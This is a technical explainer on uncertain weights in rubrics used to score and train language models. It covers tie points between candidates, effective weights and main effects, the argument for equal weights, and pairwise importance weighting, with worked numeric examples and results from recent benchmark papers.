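# Testing and hedging uncertain rubric weights: sensitivity analysis and robust optimisation

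## Weighted rubrics as search objectives, and why their weights are uncertain

A rubric is a scoring guide that lists separate criteria for judging a piece of work, such as accuracy and clarity. An assessor scores the work on each criterion, and a formula combines the scores into one total. Teachers have long graded essays this way, and developers of language models now use rubrics to compare and train models. The formula usually includes weights that set how much each criterion counts, but designers can rarely justify their exact values. Sensitivity analysis tests whether a conclusion, such as which candidate ranks first, holds when the weights change. Robust optimisation looks for a candidate that does acceptably well under every weighting the designer considers possible.

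### Basic terms

A *criterion* is one quality that a rubric scores. Suppose that a rubric has n criteria and that a judge, who may be a person or a language model, gives candidate y the score s₁(y) on the first criterion, s₂(y) on the next, and so on. The list of these scores is the candidate's *score vector*. The *weighted sum* multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds the products:

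T(y) = w₁s₁(y) + w₂s₂(y) + … + wₙsₙ(y)

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives this expression as the general form of a rubric reward. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) also require that no weight is negative and that the weights add up to 1. The set of such weight vectors is the *weight simplex*. For two criteria it is a line segment, so a single number w describes the pair (w, 1 − w). For three criteria it is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on one criterion.

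These conditions are less restrictive than they seem. Dividing every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of candidates, so any set of positive points can be divided by its sum to fit the simplex. Negative points can be converted to positive ones first, because deducting 5 points for an error is the same as awarding 5 points for avoiding it and then subtracting 5 from every candidate's score, which doesn't affect the ranking.

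The *nominal weights* are the ones written in the rubric. The *plausible set* is the part of the weight simplex that the designer cannot rule out. The designer may specify it as an interval for each weight, a list of weight vectors from different people, or only an ordering of the weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Rubrics as Rewards* that factual correctness must outweigh secondary qualities such as stylistic clarity. For a rubric with those two criteria, that principle allows any correctness weight above 0.5.

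### How a total steers a search

The simplest use of a weighted total is to select from a fixed list. A model writes several answers to a question, a judge fills in a score vector for each, and a program returns the answer with the highest total. Yang and colleagues describe the same step in data curation, where developers rank candidate responses and keep the best as training examples. The program applies the weights only once, after the judge has finished, so if somebody questions them later, recomputing the ranking from the existing score vectors takes very little computation.

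Evolutionary search over prompts or programs starts with a small population, scores its members, discards those with low totals and makes variants of the rest, either by random edits or by having a language model rewrite them. The variants form the next population, and the process repeats many times. The weights therefore determine which candidates will exist later as well as which one wins now. If the search discards a clear but less accurate prompt in round 3, round 50 will contain none of its descendants, and recomputing the final totals with different weights cannot recover them.

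Reinforcement learning uses the total to change the model itself. The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a rule for producing outputs from inputs. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, a judge supplies score vectors, and a fixed weight vector turns these into totals. The answers are then compared in pairs. A clear win earns two points and a narrow win one, with matching deductions for losses, and an answer's reward is the sum of its points. Training raises the probability of answers that did well relative to their group and lowers the probability of the others. A different weight vector can reverse a comparison, or turn a clear win into a narrow one, and so change which answers training favours. Gunjal and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which the reward is the weighted sum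 divided by the total weight. They trained for 300 steps with 16 answers per prompt. By the end of such a run, the weights have influenced which answers the model is likely to produce from then on.

### What a weight means

The ratio of two rubric weights is a rate of exchange between two criteria. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity, a candidate that gains one point of accuracy and loses 1.5 points of clarity keeps the same total, because 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5. The accuracy weight does not imply that accuracy makes up 60% of quality. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) similarly defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that compensates for a lesser achievement on another.

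The rate at which a rubric trades one criterion for another depends on the units of each score. Suppose that accuracy and clarity are both scored from 0 to 100, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the designer then decides to score clarity out of 10 without changing the weights. A loss of 10 old clarity points becomes a loss of 1 new point, which lowers the total by 0.4 instead of 4. One point of accuracy now offsets 15 old clarity points instead of 1.5, so accuracy has become ten times as valuable relative to clarity. To preserve the original trade-off, the designer would have to multiply the clarity weight by ten and then divide both weights by their new sum, which gives about 0.13 for accuracy and 0.87 for clarity. Someone who saw only those two weights would probably conclude that the designer cared mostly about clarity.

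The same change can happen less visibly when a program stretches the observed scores on each criterion to fill a common range, as programs often do. If every clarity score lies between 80 and 90, stretching that range to 0–100 makes each original point of clarity count ten times as much. The weight then applies to the gap between the worst and best clarity scores in the current batch, so a new batch with a wider spread would need a new weight.

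Many rubrics for language models use yes-or-no criteria, so the weights determine how many items of one kind make up for failing an item of another. If an essential item has a weight of 1.0 and an optional item 0.3, meeting three optional items (0.9) does not make up for failing one essential item, but meeting four (1.2) does. A designer who chose 0.3 because it seemed reasonable for "optional" has therefore accepted that four minor courtesies can outweigh one critical fact. Most designers may not check their weights for such consequences.

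### How designers set weights today

One common method turns importance categories into numbers. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question and label every item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common error or omission). For training, they set the values by hand at 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they phrased positively so that avoiding the error earns the credit. But in the prompt that produced the rubrics, they also told the models to give each item a number, with 5 for essential items, 3 or 4 for important ones, 1 or 2 for optional ones and only −1 or −2 for pitfalls.

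The two scales disagree most about pitfalls. A sample rubric from Gunjal and colleagues, for a question about the dose of sodium bicarbonate, has two essential items, three important ones, an optional one and a pitfall about the danger of overcorrection. On the training values, the pitfall carries 0.9 of 5.3 points, about 17% of the weight. On the numbers printed beside the items, it carries 1 of 23 points, about 4%, if the minus sign is ignored. The label "pitfall" does not specify a weight, so neither figure is wrong. Gunjal and colleagues concede that fixed weighted sums can be brittle and that explicit weights can be hard to tune.

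*MBABench-2.0* (2026) is a benchmark that tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets. Finance experts gave each criterion one of four levels of importance, which determines its base weight, and set a separate weight for each group of criteria. The criteria in a group share that group's weight, so a quality doesn't count for more just because someone wrote more criteria about it. The experts still have to make large judgements about importance. When all criteria apply, individual weights range from 0.08% for the file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation, a ratio of about 130 to 1.

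Experts can also assign points directly. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, which Yang and colleagues cite as an example of expert-specified weights. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) followed parts of HealthBench's method in law and finance. Its 182 professionals first chose one of six severity levels for each criterion and then an integer within that level: 8 to 10 for critically important, 4 to 7 for important, 1 to 3 for slightly important, and the corresponding negative values for harmful content. The two steps should reduce noise, but the bands are wide. Two lawyers who agree that a point is "slightly important" can still assign weights that differ by a factor of three. Independent experts later agreed with 93.9% of the judgements on whether the rubrics were valid. This supports the criteria, but an agree-or-disagree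 check does not measure how far apart two experts' integers would be.

A cheaper method is to ask a language model for the weights. Huang and colleagues used both uniform weights and weights predicted by GPT-4o as starting points for training. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) has a model revise existing weights. Rubrics tend to list many things that a good answer should contain and few that it should avoid, so an answer can easily gain points through padding. To counter this, the prompt tells the model to raise the weight of each item about something to avoid until violating it loses at least as many points as the answer could gain by adding content. The model chooses the new weight, which must be an integer no lower than the old one. The reasoning is sensible, but it establishes only that the weights should rise and by at least how much, so another model could follow the same instructions and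 choose a different integer.

Some developers distrust such numbers and fit the weights to data. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which concerns coding agents, starts with weights from a teacher model, notes that these can overemphasise secondary behaviours, and searches for weights whose totals better reproduce the order of the actual outcomes. This requires known outcomes, which a designer may have for code but seldom has for an essay. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits weights to rankings by language models that follow a written list of principles. Its full rubric has 329 items, but the paper works with an active set of 89, because many of the others describe behaviour that rarely or never arose and so give little information about their weights. Fitting weights to rankings also requires deciding whose rankings to match. Yang and colleagues instead derive weights from pairwise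 comparisons between criteria.

### Four sources of uncertainty

Uncertainty about a weight can mean several things, and a designer needs to know which apply before defining a plausible set of weights.

The designer may have no exact number in mind. Danielson observes in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, a survey of multi-criteria decision analysis, that decision-makers often struggle to state exact trade-offs, particularly under uncertainty or with many criteria. A designer may be sure that accuracy matters more than clarity but have no view on whether it should count 1.5 times as much or twice as much. If questioned further, the designer will give a number, but may have invented it in order to answer. An interval describes the designer's view better than a single number does.

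People can disagree about the weights even when each person holds a precise view. Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, asked 84 thesis supervisors to divide 100% among the criteria for each part of a thesis, and compared the average answers with the default weights of RubiSCoT, an AI grading system. The weights differed by an average of 1.7 percentage points per criterion for the research design and 6.9 for the introduction, where the developers had given academic positioning 16 points more than the supervisors did. Averaging the answers also hides differences among the supervisors. If half of a panel wants an accuracy weight of 0.4 and half wants 0.8, the mean is 0.6, which nobody on the panel wants. A larger panel would estimate that mean more precisely but wouldn't resolve the disagreement, so the separate weight vectors belong in the plausible set.

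Elicitation error is the gap between a person's judgement and the number a procedure extracts. Gursahaney and colleagues acknowledge that their supervisors reported weights instead of revealing them through grading, and that ideas about good practice may have influenced the reports. People also tend to spread weight too evenly over the criteria on a form, and to adjust it too little when the range of a scale changes. Language models have similar faults. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that models give inconsistent numerical ratings, and show anchoring when they judge several attributes at once. Repeating the question and averaging the answers reduces random error, but not a bias that all the answers share.

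Finally, the right weights may depend on the context. Gursahaney and colleagues calculated separate weights for bachelor's and master's theses and for technical and non-technical fields, and Yang and colleagues estimate new weights for every prompt. The context can also change during a training run. Huang and colleagues argue that a policy masters easy criteria such as fluency early and hard ones much later, so fixed weights keep rewarding qualities the policy already has. Gunjal and colleagues suggest, as future work, weights that stress correctness first and style or safety later. One wide set of plausible weights can cover all these cases, but if the designer knows the context in advance, a narrower set for each context is more informative.

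### The running example

The calculations in later sections use an example with four candidates, each scored from 0 to 100 on two criteria, accuracy and clarity. Accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w. Candidate A scores 90 for accuracy and 40 for clarity, so its total is 90w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 50w.

The nominal accuracy weight is 0.6, and the plausible set contains every w from 0.4 to 0.8. This range is wide, because one point of accuracy is worth two thirds of a point of clarity at w = 0.4, 1.5 points at the nominal weight and 4 points at w = 0.8.

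| Candidate | Accuracy | Clarity | Total at accuracy weight w | Total at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 40 + 50w | 70 |
| B | 40 | 90 | 90 − 50w | 60 |
| C | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| D | 60 | 55 | 55 + 5w | 58 |

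## How much a written weight matters, and the case for equal weights

A written weight sets how many points on one criterion offset a point on another, but a ranking depends on the differences between candidates, and a criterion with a large weight may contribute very little to those differences. A criterion's *effective influence* is how much it moves the total or the ranking among the candidates being compared. It depends on the written weight, how widely the candidates' scores vary on that criterion, and whether those scores correlate with the scores on other criteria.

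### Measuring effective influence

One measure is the *effective weight*, which psychologists introduced for test scores. It is the covariance between a criterion's weighted scores and the total, divided by the variance of the total:

eᵢ = cov(wᵢsᵢ, T) / var(T)

Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their mean, and covariance measures how much two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The effective weights of all the criteria add up to 1, so a designer can compare them directly with the written weights.

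Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, prefer a measure they call the *main effect*, which is the fraction by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if the criterion were held fixed. When the total has a straight-line relation to the criterion, the main effect equals the square of the correlation between them (covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1). They object to effective weights because some can be negative, so the weights cannot be shares of the variance.

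In the running example, accuracy and clarity correlate at −0.94 across the four candidates. At the nominal weights of 0.6 and 0.4, accuracy has an effective weight of 1.98 and clarity has one of −0.98, because candidates with higher totals tend to have lower clarity scores. The squared correlation between clarity and the total is 0.38, which could be mistaken for a positive influence because squaring removes the sign. The effective weight is more useful here, since a designer who wanted to reward clarity would want to know that the relationship is negative.

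Paruolo and colleagues use the example of a university dean to illustrate the causes of unequal influence. The dean scores staff on publications, teaching and administration and gives each a weight of one third. The cases below with unequal variance and with a correlation of 0.7 are theirs, and the other rows apply the same formulas. Each cell lists the values for publications, teaching and administration in that order.

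| Scores on the three criteria | Effective weights | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Equal variance, no correlation | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Publications have seven times the variance of the others | 0.78, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.78, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 | 0.23, 0.39, 0.39 | 0.23, 0.66, 0.66 |
| Administration duplicates teaching | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.80, 0.80 |
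| Everyone has the same administration score | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

(For the case of unequal variance, the paper prints 1/63 as the main effect of teaching and administration. Its own formula gives 1/9, or 0.11.)

A criterion's influence depends most obviously on how much its scores vary. If a judge gives almost every answer 7 or 8 for clarity but anything from 2 to 10 for accuracy, clarity will rarely decide a comparison, whatever its written weight. The same problem affects yes-or-no criteria. A criterion that half the candidates pass has a variance of 0.25, and one that 95% pass has a variance of about 0.05, so at equal weights the easier criterion contributes about a fifth as much variance of its own. Standardising the scores, by subtracting each criterion's mean and dividing by its standard deviation (the square root of the variance), makes the variances equal, which putting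 all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 does not. Standardising leaves the correlations between criteria unchanged.

Correlation matters because criteria that rise and fall together reinforce each other in the total. In the dean's case, teaching and administration have the same spread and written weight as publications, yet their main effects are almost three times as large. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a faculty member complaining that research has become dispensable. The complaint is fair, although the ratio is only 1.7 when measured by effective weight instead of main effect.

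Two criteria that always receive the same score are perfectly correlated, so together they give one quality double weight. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about whether a business should extend its hours, where three overlapping criteria all credit the answer for making a recommendation. Under equal weights, an answer that merely recommends something beats one that explains the benefits and drawbacks. A designer who tests a rubric by dropping one criterion at a time can miss such duplicates, as "Ensembles of rubrics" discusses.

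A criterion that every candidate passes adds the same constant to every total, so it has no influence on the ranking, even at a weight of 0.9. Deleting it for that reason would be a mistake. A safety criterion has no effective influence while all the answers are safe, but it will have a great deal as soon as one is unsafe. Effective influence depends on both the weight and the pool of candidates, and a search changes the pool as it goes. The search can also bring criteria that agreed at the start into conflict, as "Testing whether a search result survives a change of weights" explains.

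### Written weights in published rankings

Paruolo and colleagues calculated main effects for six published indices, including two university league tables from 2008 and the Human Development Index. They fitted smooth curves to the relation between each indicator and the total, using several smoothness settings, and tested statistically whether a straight line would have been adequate.

In the Times Higher Education league table of 400 universities, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 0.20 and a main effect of 0.20. Citations per faculty member had the same weight but a main effect of 0.41. The survey of recruiters had a weight of 0.10 and a main effect of 0.54. Its scores were therefore much more closely tied to the final ranking than the teacher ratio was, despite having half the weight.

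In the Shanghai ranking of about 500 universities, four of the six indicators had a weight of 0.20 and two had 0.10, but the main effects all lay between 0.67 and 0.88. Size-adjusted academic performance, with a weight of 0.10, had a larger main effect (0.75) than the count of articles in citation indexes (0.70), which had twice the weight. The six main effects add up to about 4.6. The total can exceed 1 because the indicators are correlated, so fixing one also narrows the range of the others.

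Written weights can sometimes be chosen to produce the intended influence. For straight-line relations, Paruolo and colleagues derive a formula for these weights and prove that the solution is unique. In the dean's case with a correlation of 0.7, weights of 0.46 for publications and 0.27 for each of the others would equalise the main effects. But the formula can also return negative weights, in which case no acceptable weights achieve the target. Suppose that the first of three standardised criteria correlates at 0.8 with each of the other two, which correlate at 0.4 with each other. Equal main effects then require weights of −1, 1 and 1, so the rubric would have to penalise the first criterion to give it the same influence as the others. Paruolo and colleagues found that in most instances the correlations made the stated importance impossible to achieve in this way.

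This finding is less damaging to written weights than it may seem. Some of the mismatch arises because main effects depend on the squares of the weights. With uncorrelated criteria of equal spread, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce main effects of 0.69 and 0.31, even though the weights are working as intended. More importantly, the written weights still set the exchange rate between criteria, however small a criterion's main effect is. Main effects describe what separates the existing candidates, which is what matters when selecting from a list. When a search can also reach new candidates, the exchange rate helps decide which are worth reaching.

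### Equal weights with unequal reward gains

When a language model does the scoring, its confidence also affects how much each criterion influences the total. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that answer "yes" or "no" to each criterion. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the judge's probability of "yes" and its probability of "no", so a confident judgement produces a large positive or negative score. They define the *reward gain* of a criterion as the average score of responses that satisfy it minus the average score of responses that don't. If a judge is much surer whether an answer has three paragraphs than whether its tone is warm, the paragraph count moves the total further at equal weights. In general, satisfying a criterion with weight w and gain Δ raises the expected total by wΔ, with the other criteria unchanged.

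They measured the gains on PointRubric, a dataset that includes the correct verdict for every criterion. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, the gains averaged 22.0, with a standard deviation of about 9.

A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Take three equally weighted criteria with gains of 30, 10 and 10. One response satisfies only the criterion with the gain of 30, and another satisfies the two with gains of 10. If every response that fails a criterion scores zero on it, the response that satisfies one criterion gets an average of 10 and the one that satisfies two gets 6.7. Fan and colleagues split such a difference into three parts:

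- a base signal, which is the difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain
- an imbalance term, which compares the gains of the criteria that only one of the two responses satisfies
- a residual, which collects the deviations of individual scores from the judge's typical score for a pass or a fail.

In the example, the base signal gives a 5.6-point advantage to the response that satisfies two criteria, the imbalance term gives its rival an 8.9-point advantage, and the residual is zero.

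Equalising the gains made the rankings worse. Fan and colleagues used the correct verdicts to rescale each criterion so that failing responses averaged 0 and passing ones averaged 1. They then measured the share of candidate groups that the totals put in exactly the right order. With Mistral-7B as the judge, that share fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on PointRubric, and from 14.9% to 12.4% on RubricHub-6, a harder dataset with six responses per prompt. With the stronger judge Qwen3.6-27B, it fell from 84.9% to 79.1% and from 37.0% to 22.0% on the same two datasets. The rankings got worse because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's noise. If typical errors are 3 points, a criterion with a gain of 20 has errors of 0.15 after rescaling, while one with a gain of 2 has errors of 1.5, which is larger than the average difference between a pass and a fail. A large gain is partly a sign that the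 judge can tell passes from failures on that criterion, so giving it more influence is sometimes sensible.

The proposed alternative limits extreme scores. For each group of responses, the method splits all the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and clips any score outside those two medians to the nearer one. No criterion can then contribute more than its weight multiplied by the distance between the medians. With the stronger judge, exact rankings rose from 37.0% to 42.1% on RubricHub-6, but only from 84.9% to 85.4% on PointRubric, a gain of two groups out of 417. The training result is more impressive. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on WritingBench, a test of writing ability, before training. After group-based reinforcement learning, it averaged 45.8 over three runs when the reward used raw scores and 52.2 over three runs when it used clipped ones.

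These experiments count a response as better if it satisfies more criteria, which assumes that all criteria are equally important. A further test on PointRubric instead defined the correct ranking using the dataset's official weights, which give 3 points to hard criteria and 1 to soft ones. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, applying those weights to the judge's scores produced more exact rankings than equal weights in four, fewer in four and the same number in two. Weights that a small network learned from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten, mostly by less than two percentage points. So even when a rubric's weights are correct by definition, applying them to a judge's uneven scores may gain nothing over equal weights.

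### The argument for equal weights

Howard Wainer, in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), and Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), argued for equal weights long before anyone trained a language model. They were concerned with predicting an outcome, such as a student's later grades, from several measurements. The usual method was to estimate a weight for each measurement from past cases. They argued that one could often standardise the measurements, add them up with equal weights, and predict about as well, or better on new cases. Applied to a rubric, the argument has three premises:

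- The criteria point the same way, so that a higher score on any of them is a reason to think the work better. The designer can reverse the ones that don't.
- The criteria correlate positively, so that work that is good in one respect tends to be good in others.
- Estimated weights carry error, because they come from a limited sample or an unsteady judge. Equal weights may be wrong, but they don't vary with the sample.

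Equal weights lose little compared with the best weights, and may beat estimated ones. In Wainer's and Dawes's setting, the equal weights apply to standardised scores. If equal written weights are applied to raw scores instead, a criterion with seven times the variance of the others will dominate the total.

A formula makes it possible to check how much work each premise does. Let w and v be two weight vectors for standardised criteria, and let R be the correlation matrix, a square table that holds the correlation between every pair of criteria and has 1s on its diagonal. The totals under w and v correlate at

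w′Rv / √(w′Rw · v′Rv)

where w′Rv means multiplying each entry of R by the weight that w gives to its row and the weight that v gives to its column, and adding up the results. Take two criteria with correlation r, and compare equal weights (0.5, 0.5) with unequal ones (0.8, 0.2). Then w′Rv and w′Rw both equal 0.5 + 0.5r, and v′Rv equals 0.68 + 0.32r. The table gives the result for three values of r. It also gives the share of pairs of candidates that the two weightings put in opposite orders if the scores follow a normal distribution, and the correlation that a rough estimate of (0.65, 0.35), halfway between the two, would achieve with (0.8, 0.2).

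| Correlation of the criteria | Equal weights against (0.8, 0.2) | Pairs in opposite orders | Halfway estimate against (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 9% | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.86 | 17% | 0.97 |
| −0.6 | 0.64 | 28% | 0.94 |

The right weights are (0.8, 0.2) in every row, far from equal, and only the correlation between the criteria changes. If the criteria correlate at 0.6, a designer who wrote equal weights has lost very little. Weights halfway between equal and right would raise the score's correlation with the correctly weighted score by only 0.03. If the criteria correlate at −0.6, the same halfway weights would raise it by 0.30.

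The case for equal weights therefore depends on the criteria being positively correlated. The criteria must also point the same way, but they do so in all three rows, and this does not prevent the loss in the last one. Error in estimated weights is a reason to distrust them, and if the error is large enough, equal weights may still be the better choice. But when the criteria conflict, equal weights can also be badly wrong. Their stability from sample to sample does not help if they are far from the weights the designer would endorse.

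Even when criteria are positively correlated, large differences in weight can still change the totals. Suppose ten criteria all correlate with each other at 0.3. If five of them have three times the weight of the other five, the weighted total still correlates at 0.98 with the equal-weight total. If one criterion has half of the weight and the other nine share the rest equally, the correlation drops to 0.87. The argument for equal weights therefore covers moderate disagreements about weights much better than it covers a criterion that ought to dominate, as factual correctness does in many rubrics. A high correlation over a whole pool also doesn't guarantee the same winner. Even at 0.96, the two totals order about one pair in eleven differently, and close competitors at the top are the most likely to switch.

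Equal weights are a poor choice for the four candidates in the running example. Their totals under equal weights and under weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for clarity correlate at only 0.23. Equal weights tie A and B at 65 points, while the 0.8 accuracy weight puts A first with 80 and B last with 50. If these four had been picked from a larger pool of ordinary drafts, accuracy and clarity might well have correlated positively in that pool, since capable writers tend to do better on both. A designer who measured the correlation there would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the finalists.

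### Importance-aware weighting

Yang and colleagues think that equal weights harm rubric evaluation. In one of their examples, a question about the capital of France, an answer with the wrong city beats the right one under equal weights because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. Their method, importance-aware criteria weighting (ICW), has a language model compare the importance of two criteria at a time instead of assigning numbers to a whole rubric at once.

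The model sees each pair of criteria twice, once in each order. If it prefers the same criterion both times, ICW records that criterion as α times as important as the other, where α is a fixed number the designer chooses. If the answers disagree or the model is neutral, ICW records a ratio of 1. The ratio for criterion i against criterion j goes in row i, column j of a square matrix.

Ideally, every ratio in the matrix would equal the ratio of two weights. To obtain the weights, ICW takes the matrix's principal eigenvector, a list of positive numbers that keep the same proportions when multiplied by the matrix, and rescales it to add up to 1. Suppose α is 2 and the model ranks accuracy above both clarity and formatting, and clarity above formatting. The matrix and weights are then as follows.

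| | Accuracy | Clarity | Formatting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Clarity | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Formatting | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.20 |

The consistency check uses the stretching factor, called the principal eigenvalue. With K criteria, it equals K if all the ratios are consistent and exceeds K otherwise. ICW subtracts K from it and divides by K − 1 to get a consistency index. In the example, the eigenvalue is 3.054 and the index is 0.027. The index is slightly above zero because two successive ratios of 2 imply a ratio of 4 between accuracy and formatting, but the method can only record 2. If the model had preferred formatting to accuracy, the three preferences would form a cycle. Each weight would then be one third, and the index would be 0.25, about nine times as high.

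ICW divides the index by the average index of random matrices of the same size. If this ratio exceeds a threshold, the model compares every pair again with its earlier answers and reasons in view, and ICW keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent. This check can catch contradictions, but it won't catch a model that consistently overrates formatting.

For the main experiment, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to set the weights and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to decide whether each response met each criterion. All the methods used the same rubrics and verdicts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the response with the higher total was the one the benchmark labels as better, counting ties as half. "Direct" weights come from asking GPT-4.1 for all the numbers at once. "Overlap-adjusted" weights come from an earlier method, RRD-WU, which gives less weight to criteria that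 correlate with others and ignores how important each criterion is.

| Benchmark | Equal | Direct | Overlap-adjusted | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

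ICW beats equal weights on all six benchmarks, by between 1.3 and 4.2 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 5.79% is the relative improvement on the precise-instruction benchmark. Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which gives ICW an advantage because equal weights have nothing to tune. The gains also depend on which model gives the verdicts. With Gemini-3.5-Flash, the gain on the chat part of RM-Bench shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.3, and with GPT-4.1-mini, ICW scores 0.3 points below equal weights on ResearchQA.

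Although ICW beats equal weights by an average of 2.6 points over the six benchmarks, these results fit Wainer and Dawes's argument fairly well. The overlap adjustment alone gains 1.7 points, nearly two thirds of the improvement. It counts repeated qualities less and takes no account of importance. The benchmarks also lean towards hard comparisons. RubricBench, for instance, selects samples with misleading surface features, so the better response may well lose on some of the minor criteria. The argument for equal weights is weakest when criteria conflict in this way.

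The exact size of the weights seems to matter much less than their order. In ICW, α, not the comparisons, determines whether accuracy is twice or five times as important as clarity. Yang and colleagues report that ICW's accuracy changes little once α is 2 or more. This is encouraging for a designer who can rank the criteria but not quantify them, although the result comes from pairwise choices on fixed responses and may not carry over to a long search.

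Yang and colleagues also trained three small Qwen models with the resulting totals as rewards. They report length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers. Qwen2.5-3B's win rate was 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% with ICW. ICW's lead over equal weights was 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. However, GPT-4.1 both set the ICW weights and judged the trained models, so a model that had learned GPT-4.1's priorities would do well on this test even if no one else shared them. The paper also gives only one figure per model and method, so it's hard to tell how much of a 3- or 4-point gap would reappear in another training run.

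The amount of computation may also be an obstacle. Each round takes K(K − 1) queries for a rubric with K criteria, or 90 queries for ten criteria, and the average input per prompt with GPT-4.1 ranged from about 40,000 to 186,000 tokens across the benchmarks. The same weights then apply to every response to that prompt, so the computation is easier to justify in training, where each prompt has many responses, than in a one-off comparison.

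### Fitting weights to outcomes

Weights can also come from known outcomes, as in the method that *Before the Rollout Ends* applies to coding agents' test results. The method's measure of success is pairwise accuracy. Each pair contains one successful and one failed attempt at the same task, and the accuracy is the share of pairs in which the successful attempt has the higher total.

A search like this can easily fit the weights to accidents in the judge's scores. To prevent that, the method makes 200 altered copies of the scores, in which each score on the five-point scale has a 10% chance of dropping by a point and a 10% chance of rising by one. It then maximises the average pairwise accuracy over all the copies, so weights that work only for one exact set of scores do badly. The search starts from several weight vectors, including equal weights, and changes one weight at a time, choosing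 from zero and values between 0.5 and 5. It also tries swapping a criterion that has weight for one that has none, and gives weight to at most six criteria.

Pairwise accuracy rose from 66.4% with a teacher model's weights to 72.9% with the fitted weights on 3,410 pairs that the search had not used. But the search had used 13,639 other pairs of the same attempts, so the result doesn't establish that the weights would work on new attempts. When the rubrics later served as rewards in training, the totals agreed with the test results on 60.9% of pairs. The paper warns against comparing this figure directly with the earlier ones, since the policy's behaviour had changed. It compares the fitted weights with the teacher's, not with equal weights, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement equal weights would have achieved.

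The altered scores protect against small random errors by the judge. They don't protect against a criterion that the judge consistently misreads, or against tests that reward the wrong thing, because the fit assumes the test results are correct. The method also needs several past attempts at the same task, with a score on every criterion and a reliable outcome for each attempt. At least one attempt must have succeeded and another failed, or there are no pairs to learn from. Essays seldom come with such outcomes, and anyone deciding which past essays were good would face the same trade-offs that made the weights uncertain.

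## Testing whether a ranking survives a change of weights

With a fixed list of candidates and their score vectors, a designer can work out exactly which weights produce each ranking. "Testing whether a search result survives a change of weights" covers the harder case, in which the weights also influenced which candidates exist.

### Tie points and ranking regions

Two candidates y and z tie when the weighted differences between their scores cancel out:

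w₁(s₁(y) − s₁(z)) + … + wₙ(sₙ(y) − sₙ(z)) = 0

With only accuracy and clarity, suppose that y leads z by a points on accuracy and trails it by c points on clarity. At accuracy weight w, the lead is worth wa and the deficit costs (1 − w)c. The two are equal at the *tie point*

w = c / (a + c)

and y ranks above z at every higher w. In the running example, A leads B by 50 points on accuracy and trails it by 50 on clarity, so A passes B at w = 0.5. C passes B at 28/50 = 0.56, and D passes B at 35/55 = 0.636. A passes C at 0.44 and D at 0.333. C and D never tie, because C has the higher score on both criteria. Four of these tie points fall inside the plausible set and divide it into five intervals, each with its own ranking.

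| Accuracy weight | Ranking | Share of the plausible set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.44 | B, C, A, D | 10% |
| 0.44 to 0.5 | B, A, C, D | 15% |
| 0.5 to 0.56 | A, B, C, D | 15% |
| 0.56 to 0.636 | A, C, B, D | 19% |
| 0.636 to 0.8 | A, C, D, B | 41% |

With more criteria, the tie equation describes a *hyperplane*, which is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space it cuts. On the triangle for three criteria, it is a straight line with y ahead on one side and z ahead on the other. The lines for all pairs of candidates divide the triangle into pieces, and the ranking is the same throughout each piece.

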